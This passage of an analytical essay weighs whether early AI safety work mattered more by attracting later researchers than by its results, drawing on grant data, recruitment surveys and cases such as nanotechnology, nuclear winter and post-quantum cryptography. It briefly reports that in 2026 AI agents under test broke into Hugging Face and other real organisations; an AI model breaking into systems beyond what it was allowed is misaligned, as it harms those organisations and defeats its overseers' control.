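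This money shows up in universities' spending on technical AI safety, which rose from nothing in 2015 to $1.2 million in 2016, more than a third of the field's total increase that year. The grants are the clearest case in the record of early work attracting money that then attracted researchers. It is less clear how much of the money to credit to the book, because Musk had said before it came out that he invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on what they were doing. He might have paid for safety research anyway. The grants were also temporary, with many due to end in 2018, and observers at the time worried that funding would drop sharply. Myers found that a grant's effect on a scientist's choice of subject fades within about five years, which suggests they were right to worry.

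*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other machine-learning researchers, described five problems that people could study in existing systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions don't mention vases. Bostrom's book had already drawn attention to the subject, and the paper was meant to make it easier to work on. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in the same year, the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened, and OpenAI's safety work picked up pace. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March. Because these events all happened within a year, annual figures can't show which mattered most.

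Growth then seems to have slowed. McAleese lists five technical groups that started in 2016, but only six that started from 2017 to 2020. Three years after *Concrete Problems*, the conferences accepted nine safety papers out of 2,701. Some of the apparent slowdown may come from the data, since a list compiled in 2025 can easily miss groups that opened in 2018 and closed in 2020. Still, anyone who judged the early work at the end of 2019 would have concluded that it had attracted rather few people, as would anyone who judged Ned Seeman's work on DNA nanotechnology after its first decade.

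### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI became widely discussed. If ChatGPT created the modern field of AI safety, its growth should begin after that date.

The jump in new organisations came earlier, in the two years before ChatGPT, and the rate hardly changed afterwards. McAleese lists 23 technical groups that started in 2021 and 2022, and 25 that started in 2023 and 2024. About 60% of the technical staff he counted in 2025 worked for groups that already existed at the end of 2022, though some of those groups did much of their hiring later. OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3, released in 2020, may have persuaded some founders that the problem was getting closer. Philanthropic money was also unusually easy to get in 2021 and 2022. Much of it came from donors whom effective altruists had already won over, so the growth it funded was at least partly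 self-driven.

The timing of the growth in safety papers fits well with ChatGPT having caused it. The number of papers roughly doubled in 2023 and then more than tripled in 2024. Authors submit papers months before a conference accepts them, so research that began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mostly have appeared in 2024.

Papers also exceeded their earlier trend by much more than staff did. In 2022 McAleese fitted a curve to past growth that predicted 484 technical staff in 2025. He counted 604 that year, so the excess over the trend was about 20% of the total. Papers grew by about 36% a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that rate there would have been some 120 in 2025. The conferences accepted 744, so the excess was 84% of the total. Three years of small numbers are a poor basis for a projection, and either trend might have slowed without ChatGPT. But an obvious explanation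 for the gap between 20% and 84% is that the safety organisations kept growing more or less as before while researchers from elsewhere took up the subject.

The papers support this. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, through an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 with available text did. Papers with no such link account for 85% of the growth between those two years. The true share is somewhat lower, because the search missed organisations that weren't on its list and credits in appendices.

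Early work may still have helped bring in the newcomers. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, suggests that early writers developed arguments, and that their first followers built skills and organisations, often through research of little direct use. When AI drew wider attention from 2022 onwards, people could use these arguments, skills and organisations to build careers. He offers this as a simplified story without data, but if it is right, the elasticity of later work can remain high even when an outside event triggers the growth.

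For example, suppose the field had 400 people when ChatGPT came out and 1,200 a few years later. Two explanations fit that growth equally well. If ChatGPT tripled the field regardless of its starting size, then starting with 1% more people (404) would have led to 1,212, which is also 1% more, so the elasticity is 1. If ChatGPT added 800 people regardless of the starting size, then starting with 404 would have led to 1,204, which is only a third of a percent more, so the elasticity is 0.33.

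The papers' subjects help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. About a third of the 2,328 papers deal with adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. Companies that sell chatbots need to stop customers from making them misbehave, and would need to even if philosophers hadn't written about superintelligence in 2014. Roughly another third are on subjects that early safety researchers largely defined, such as deceptive AI and scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and the three conferences have accepted 164 papers on it. Most of the rest concern interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, which grew out of work both inside and outside the safety community.

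### What people say brought them in

Another way to find out why people joined is to ask them, as Open Philanthropy did in a 2020 survey of 217 people. Most of them worked on problems affecting the long-term future or were interested in doing so. According to *Introduction & Takeaways* by Rose, who ran the survey, it was open only to people he, his colleagues or their advisers expected to do especially valuable work, and most respondents took two or three hours to complete it. Not all of them worked on AI. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), Rose sorted them into groups that also included policy, global priorities research, and a large group whose plans were unclear, partly because so many were young.

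Open Philanthropy asked each person to name the four things that had most increased the good they could expect to do. Of the 867 answers, 45 to 50% had to do with effective altruism or related ideas and communities. The others included natural altruism and "my mom". When respondents divided credit among their few largest influences, about 40% went to organisations, 30% to particular people they had talked to, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and online forums. Bostrom's works did well on every measure, as did those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote many of the earliest arguments about dangerous AI. Rose found that credit was spread much more evenly than in a scenario he had thought plausible, where a few efforts mattered a hundred times more than the others.

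The funder ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the results:

| Influence, named without prompting | Share who put it in their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
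| Future of Humanity Institute | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 3% |

The published list of common answers includes no technical papers on AI safety. Most of the recruiting seems to have come from activities meant to recruit people and from a few widely read authors. This is evidence against one version of the 2015 claim, in which an early researcher attracts others by publishing research. However, the surveys may understate the effect of research, because student groups need material to read and speakers to invite, and mentors must have learned the subject somewhere.

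Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how long a book can take to affect the field. Somebody gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He trained in machine learning for years before he started safety research on the side in 2022, with a small grant. In 2023 he joined MATS, a research fellowship, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The book may have been just as necessary, but it took eight years to have this effect, and Open Philanthropy's survey, which is five years old, would not yet have recorded it.

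Both surveys have serious biases. Rose calls his data mainly "success stories", because people whom the movement put off were not there to answer. Open Philanthropy knew who had written each answer and was asking about organisations it funded. In 2020 it also took advice on the survey's design from the leaders of some of those organisations, and in 2023 it found some respondents through groups whose job is to bring people in. The capacity-building essay acknowledges most of these problems and says its author's team tries to correct for them.

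A survey of people's top influences gives each person's answer the same weight, so even honest answers don't show how much of their work would not have happened without those influences. Neel Nanda, who now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, says he had been pretty sure he would go into finance. The friends and advisers who changed his mind may account for his whole career. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance, guesses that friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner, which would be 5% of a ten-year career.

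80,000 Hours allows for people who would have joined the field anyway when it estimates BlueDot's effect. If the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in the field 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can take credit for almost 100 careers. That is a large result for a team of seven, but the 10% is an assumption. 80,000 Hours also thinks AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate field-building. It does field-building itself, so it is not a neutral judge.

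### What governments and companies used

Governments entered the field right after ChatGPT's release. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced AI in 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. McAleese counted 135 people working on safety at these three in 2025, about an eighth of everyone on his lists. Public interest in chatbots is the most likely reason the three exist. Early work had more influence on who worked there than on their creation. In 2024 the American institute chose Paul Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, to lead its safety work.

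The incidents of 2026 came too late to affect any of the numbers above. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. ICLR and ICML had already chosen their papers for the year, so any effect on research will appear in 2027 at the earliest.

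The responses came within weeks, and some relied on people from the older field. METR, which grew out of a research group that Christiano founded, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. In September Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Bringing in outside evaluators requires that some already exist, and METR, Apollo and the British institute had about 100 technical staff between them in 2025.

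The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed later that month owes less to early safety research. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Banks and listed companies have had all of these for decades, and a corporate lawyer could have proposed them. Governments would probably have wanted some response anyway after agents had broken into a real company. As with bioethics, a large part of the early researchers' influence came from being available to consult. Without their work, governments would have had fewer people to ask and might have treated the attack as an ordinary computer security problem.

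### A range for the elasticity

As a rough estimate, 1% more early work led to between 0.05% and 0.5% more later work, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.5. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text, about 600, or 26%, had a link to a safety organisation or funder. The low estimate assumes that only a fifth of this linked work grew in proportion to the early work, because most of the researchers would have entered the field anyway, and that none of the other work did. This gives 0.2 × 0.26, or about 0.05. The high estimate assumes that all the linked work grew in proportion, along with a third of the rest, because about a third of the papers are on subjects that early researchers defined. This gives 0.26 + 0.33 × 0.74, or about 0.5.

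Even the low figure would be enough for attention to outweigh results. Two small organisations did most of the work before 2017, which probably came to about 200 researcher-years. Assuming steady growth between the staff counts, safety organisations did another 3,400 by the end of 2025. If they do about a quarter of the field's work, the same as their share of its papers, the total for the whole field is around 14,000. With a relevance of 0.3, the break-even elasticity is 0.3 × 200 / 14,000, or 0.004. Each early year of work drew in about three and a half later years at an elasticity of 0.05, and 35 at 0.5. These figures include later work that doesn't help with the intended problem.

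These numbers are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. The fifth and the third are judgements, and the timing is consistent with a figure close to zero. ChatGPT might have produced a field of about the same size by 2026 with different founders. The record also shows at best the effect of the early work as a whole, while the elasticity concerns the effect of adding a little more. *Superintelligence* may have helped to bring in Musk's $10 million, but a second book on the same subject in 2015 would not have brought in another donor like him. If most of the effect came from a few pieces of work that were the first of their kind, an ordinary extra year of work in 2015 could have drawn in far less than the average.

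Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Both surveys went mainly to people with ties to the organisations that ran or funded recruitment, but about three-quarters of the safety papers have no known link to any of those organisations. Nobody has asked the people who wrote those papers whether they started working on safety because of ChatGPT, a colleague's suggestion or something from 2014 that they had read.

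## When attention misses the problem or makes it worse

The amount of later work that early research attracts doesn't show whether that later work helped. If a year of early work attracts 35 more years of work, but the newcomers spend it all on a different question, the original problem is no closer to a solution. If the newcomers make the danger arrive sooner, it would have been better to attract nobody.

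The on-target share is the fraction of the attracted work that helps with the intended problem. In the earlier example of a young field, a year of work had to attract 0.3 years of useful later work for attention to outweigh results. With an on-target share of 1%, it would have to attract 30 years of work in total.

### How materials science took over nanotechnology

In 1986 Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about machines that could build things by placing molecules precisely. He called the machines assemblers and the subject nanotechnology. He thought assemblers could make almost anything without pollution, but warned that ones able to copy themselves might threaten life on Earth. He considered assemblers inevitable and wanted people to prepare.

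In a 1959 talk, Richard Feynman had described building with single atoms, but few people took up the idea until Drexler popularised it, according to Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it has a reason to credit him. Better evidence comes from his main opponent, Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering new carbon molecules. In an exchange of letters published in Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), Smalley told Drexler that reading the book in 1991 was "the trigger event" for his own work in the field. Politicians were interested too. In 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Al Gore, was a big fan of the subject, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

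President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, when Gore was his vice-president. Smalley was among its leading advocates. Congress gave it $422 million for the first year, and by 2005 its annual funding had passed $1 billion. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Lane and Kalil (2005) describe how they promoted the programme inside the White House. They trace it to Feynman's talk, a new kind of microscope, and agency staff who began meeting in 1996, and they give Drexler no part in its origins.

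Drexler didn't get any of the nanotechnology money either. It went to materials, electronics and medical research that chemists and physicists could already do. A law passed in 2003 promised nearly $3.7 billion over four years but nothing for Drexler's proposals, a complaint made in Foresight Institute's *Let the nanotech wars begin*. An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was feasible. According to The New Atlantis (2004), an industry group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. Nanotechnology Now reports that the final law called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead.

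Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed a change in the meaning of "nanotechnology". Once the word covered any technology with very small features, specialists in many fields could apply it to research they were already doing and share in the excitement. They also feared that public worry about the dangers of his version would lose them funding, which gave them a reason to distance themselves from it.

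The argument between Drexler and Smalley was partly about chemistry. Smalley said an assembler would need "fingers" to control every atom in a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together at the right place and angle, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said controlling the result takes something like an enzyme, but known enzymes work only in water and can't make steel or silicon. Drexler thought engineers could choose reactions that worked in a dry machine, but Smalley expected very few would. Nobody had built an assembler, so experiments couldn't settle the matter, and Drexler asked for an independent review.

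They also disagreed about publicity. Smalley had read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of the children assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the children were deeply worried about them. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler argued that the dangers made research more urgent, and that false reassurance would lead to a worse backlash.

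It is hard to say how much of the initiative's budget to credit to Drexler, because better microscopes and the new carbon molecules might have led to a similar programme without him. The share that went towards his goal was small but probably not zero, since in the same exchange he counted protein engineering and research on self-assembly as progress. The initiative also helped DNA nanotechnology, which builds structures with molecular precision. But the experiments closest to his idea got nothing. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, called for some basic exploratory ones in 2006, and The New Atlantis later reported that even those had received no federal research money. This was no great loss if Smalley was right about the chemistry, but if Drexler was right, twenty years of successful publicity had brought money to a large field that had his field's name and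 very little of its content.

The same could happen to AI safety, since about a third of its papers deal with attacks and safeguards that matter to companies' current products. But some of these methods may also help with the later problem, unlike stain-resistant trousers, an early use of nanotechnology.

### Hostility from established scientists

Muehlhauser thought that people in molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the two fields among his cases that grew slowly, might have made the same mistakes. Cryonics is freezing people whom medicine can no longer help, in the hope that doctors in the far future can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and companies have frozen only about 250 people in the half-century since.

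In both fields, the early advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work. They got a lot of press coverage, which annoyed scientists in the nearest established fields, chemists in one case and cryobiologists (who study living tissue at low temperatures) in the other. These scientists thought ideas with little evidence were getting more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the coverage had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about the people they most needed to recruit.

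According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

Muehlhauser warns that Darwin, who was on one side of this dispute, may be biased. Muehlhauser is also very unsure that hostility slowed either field, since both may have stayed small simply because scientists doubted that frozen people could be revived or assemblers built. Drexler's career doesn't quite fit the pattern. He published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, although his detailed engineering analysis came only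 in 1992. So an early technical paper doesn't guarantee good relations with neighbouring fields.

### Awareness and inclination

In his follow-up paper on movement growth, Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model of how publicity can backfire. It describes people by how much they know about a movement (awareness) and how favourably they view it, or would if they knew more (inclination). People high on both join and promote the movement. People who know a lot about it and dislike it become opponents, and they influence everyone who hears about it later.

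He compared publicity, which makes more people aware of the movement, with advocacy, which reaches fewer people but improves what they think of it. Which is better depends on where the movement is heading. When its final size is fixed, either because nearly everyone will come to agree or because the task needs only so many people, publicity is usually better, since it gets the movement to that size sooner. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains ten a day and will end up with 100,000. Ten extra recruits move its growth forward by a day, which adds a day's work from each of the 90,000 people still to come, or about 25 years of work per recruit.

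The answer changes if everyone eventually hears of the movement and only some approve, because publicity can then alter its final size. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the same movement would grow to a million members. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people immediately but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. It moves growth forward by a month, which is worth about 81,000 years of work, but the movement ends up 10,000 people smaller and loses 200,000 years of work over twenty years at full size. The stunt still looks like a success early on, because 1% of the movement's current size is only 100 people.

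On these figures, the loss overtakes the gain about eight years after the movement reaches full size. If people had to solve the problem before then, the stunt would still have been worth it. So the case for avoiding controversy is strongest for someone who thinks the problem is decades away, and much weaker for someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027.

Small changes in opinion can also have large effects. If opinions in a population of a billion follow a bell curve, and only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average join a movement, it will have 72,000 members. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000. However, all these effects shrink if outside events drive most of the movement's growth.

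In the model, technical work is one way to improve inclination, since it shows that the people involved are serious and that something useful can be done. Cotton-Barratt thought that a lack of credible direct work was holding back attention to existential risk in 2015. Some evidence since then suggests that ignorance has been a bigger obstacle than dislike. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that a public event at Harvard raised concern about AI, most among people who had known little about the subject.

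But experts who were already worried had more reason to read about safety, and people who find the subject ridiculous rarely attend events about it. Publicity could be persuading the people who attend while putting off others who would not be counted in either survey.

### Nuclear winter

The scientists who warned of nuclear winter announced their results to the public before their colleagues could read the technical work. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from forests and cities burning after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan then estimated how much colder the Earth would get. Sagan described their results on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, and at a public conference in Washington the next day. *Science*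 published their paper on 23 December.

In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that a nuclear war of several thousand megatons could cool the land to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so they couldn't calculate how much heat from the oceans would warm the continents. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who used a three-dimensional model, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder and that the apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. Sagan's reputation suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in South Asia. The smoke didn't rise high enough, and he later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

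By then the warning may already have had its main effect. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him. The world's stock of nuclear warheads began to fall after 1986. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy and good reasons to spend less on weapons, so his remark doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the models. If Sagan had waited three years for better models, he would have had a more accurate but less frightening result.

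Researchers did little work on the subject after the Cold War until 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues used modern climate models and found that smoke could stay in the upper atmosphere for years, longer than the early models had suggested. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had argued in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot to high altitudes than Robock's group assumed.

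As of 2026, scientists agree that enough smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth severely, but they still disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would put there. In a 2025 report, the US National Academies stressed the uncertainty at each step from the explosions to the effect on harvests. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

This only weakly supports the view that publicity damages a young field. The first estimates made other scientists suspicious, but funding might have dried up after the Cold War even if Sagan had been more careful. The lasting harm was to the credibility of the estimates, since many people who remember the correction believe it disproved the whole idea.

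### Whether concern about AI sped it up

Recruiting people who then build the thing they were warned about is a worse failure than losing recruits. There is good evidence that early concern about AI helped create three of the leading AI companies, although each also had other causes.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and Demis Hassabis had approached Peter Thiel, one of the company's first investors, around a 2010 conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind after Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him to take the risk seriously.

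In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. They and several others founded OpenAI in December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mostly for the influence that came with a partnership and a seat on the board.

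Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million.

Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took it seriously as a goal, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic and may have exaggerated, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he had direct knowledge of why it was started.

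Yudkowsky himself thinks the result was terrible. He wrote on Twitter that the launch of OpenAI had destroyed an early spirit of cooperation between developers and badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Tallinn had doubts about his own investment. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another company was also proliferation.

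Anthropic defended the opposite view in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that many safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so some of the people working on safety need to have such models. It also said that it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That was a responsible decision, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by months at most.

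Altman gave a different defence in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He argued that if powerful AI comes early, while computing power is still scarce, progress should be more gradual and society will have more time to adapt at each stage. This could be true, but the belief also suits his interests as the head of an AI company.

Later events make it doubtful that cautious founders stay in control. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in 2026. These companies may still be more careful than whoever would have taken their place, but nobody can observe that.

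Safety research can also speed up AI through its results. Paul Christiano helped develop a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, partly as a step towards controlling more capable systems. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, arguing that companies would have found other ways to make their models useful, and that holding the method back would have slowed progress at first but made it more sudden later.

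We can roughly calculate how much acceleration would cancel the benefits of attention. On the earlier estimates, the first 200 researcher-years of AI safety work drew in between 700 and 7,000 more by the end of 2025. If safety organisations do a quarter of the field's work, the whole field was by then doing about 4,400 researcher-years of work a year. Bringing dangerous AI forward by a year would lose about that much work. An acceleration of two months would therefore cancel everything the early work drew in at the low estimate, and about 19 months would do so at the high estimate.

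Nobody knows how much early concern about AI sped up its development. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out. Without OpenAI, another company could plausibly have set off the same race a year or two later. If OpenAI would not have existed without early concern, that concern may therefore have sped up AI development enough to matter.

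If warnings about AI helped to create the company that released ChatGPT, then the safety field drove part of its own growth after that release, and the elasticity of later work was higher than it seemed. But an early researcher could hardly count this as a success, because the newcomers arrived at the same time as the danger and had less time to deal with it.

### Whether talk of extinction displaces other concerns

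Critics have long argued that attention to the later problem comes at the expense of people AI is harming now. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature* soon published an editorial urging them to stop talking about doomsday when AI poses risks today. A House of Lords committee later took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

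Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how the displacement would work in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs must get less attention. Rules aimed at superintelligence could also get in the way of other goals. For instance, limits on releasing AI models openly might make it harder to prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of a rogue AI could also draw policymakers to AI safety in general.

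*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests that the way safety is defined can also misdirect attention. If safety means only preventing future catastrophes, research on present harms automatically loses priority, and governments won't consult the people who know most about those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the displacement happens in people's minds. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate harms, headlines about its benefits, or no headlines. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

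The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

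One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe expected the impact of immediate harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance.

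These results are good evidence against the simple claim that a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. They provide little evidence about the version that Richards and colleagues put forward, because someone rating risks can give all of them a higher score, while a committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

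The evidence from institutions after the spring of 2023 is mostly reassuring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose, though searches about copyright may not have. Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Algorithmic Justice League and similar groups won major grants, and in November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects.

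None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT made every question about AI more prominent, so concern about present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without that talk. Climate change may have drawn attention away from air pollution in a similar way. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes from the same sources as much of the world's greenhouse gas, yet it gets far less attention than climate change.

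The critics have better examples in British policy. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The emphasis was on crime and national security, though, so fear of extinction may have had little to do with the change. In the United States, both kinds of concern lost out when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

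Experts also still worry about risks other than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most through 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

Displaced researchers are harder to detect than displaced laws, because a person who chooses AI safety at 22 never appears in the records of the field she would have joined. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this displacement when he estimated the value of recruiting one person to effective altruism. He started with $700,000 worth of direct work and cut the figure to $300,000, partly because future work might be worth less and partly because some recruits would have done something useful anyway. Both figures were his own guesses. The surveys of what brought people into AI safety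 included detailed questions about who had influenced them but none about what they had given up, though one would have been easy to add.

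## What early results are worth when the problem arrives

Early work may attract many people, but someone still has to produce results that solve the problem. The main rival to Cotton-Barratt's claim is that early researchers sometimes produce such results themselves, and that people use them decades later regardless of whom they recruited. Several problems that were distant when researchers started on them have since arrived or come close, so we can check which early results people used and which they discarded.

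### Quantum-resistant cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a method from the 1970s, relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of a very large number. Shor's algorithm of 1994, which drew so many people into quantum computing, would let a large quantum computer find them quickly. It would also break the elliptic-curve methods that are now more common. No computer that can do this is known to exist yet, so cryptographers have had over 30 years to prepare.

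They knew exactly what to prepare for. A replacement had to rest on a problem that neither kind of computer could solve efficiently, and mathematicians could look for one without knowing how anyone would build the machine. In 2005 Oded Regev proposed a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees a table of numbers A and a list b, where

b = A·s + e (mod q)

and has to find the secret list s. Without e, this is a set of ordinary equations that a student could solve. But e adds a small random error to each equation, and nobody has found an efficient way to undo the errors. Regev showed that solving typical cases would also solve the hardest cases of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

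Regev's scheme needed impractically large keys. In 2010 he, Vadim Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert shrank them by giving the table a regular structure, which attackers might be able to exploit. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate schemes of any kind, and it accepted 69 into its first round. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several of them, later counted nearly half as broken. He counted a scheme as broken if at least one proposed version fell below NIST's minimum security level. One of the 69, SIKE, was unbroken until July 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to break it in about an hour on a single processor core.

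NIST has chosen five of the 69. The first three standards took effect on 14 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, derive from Regev's problem. The third builds signatures from methods that date from the 1970s, before anyone was thinking about a quantum threat. Adoption has been quick where a software update is enough. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the world's web traffic, found that support among browsers and other clients rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026.

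Equipment takes much longer to change. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years from a standard to full integration, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Adding the eight years of selection gives 18 to 28 years, so a process that began in 2016 should end between 2034 and 2044. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST plans to disallow the old methods after 2035. If NIST had instead asked for candidates at the end of 2026 and then moved at the same pace, the transition would end between 2044 and 2054.

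Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at a law firm, told congressional staff that policymakers often pay for security after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

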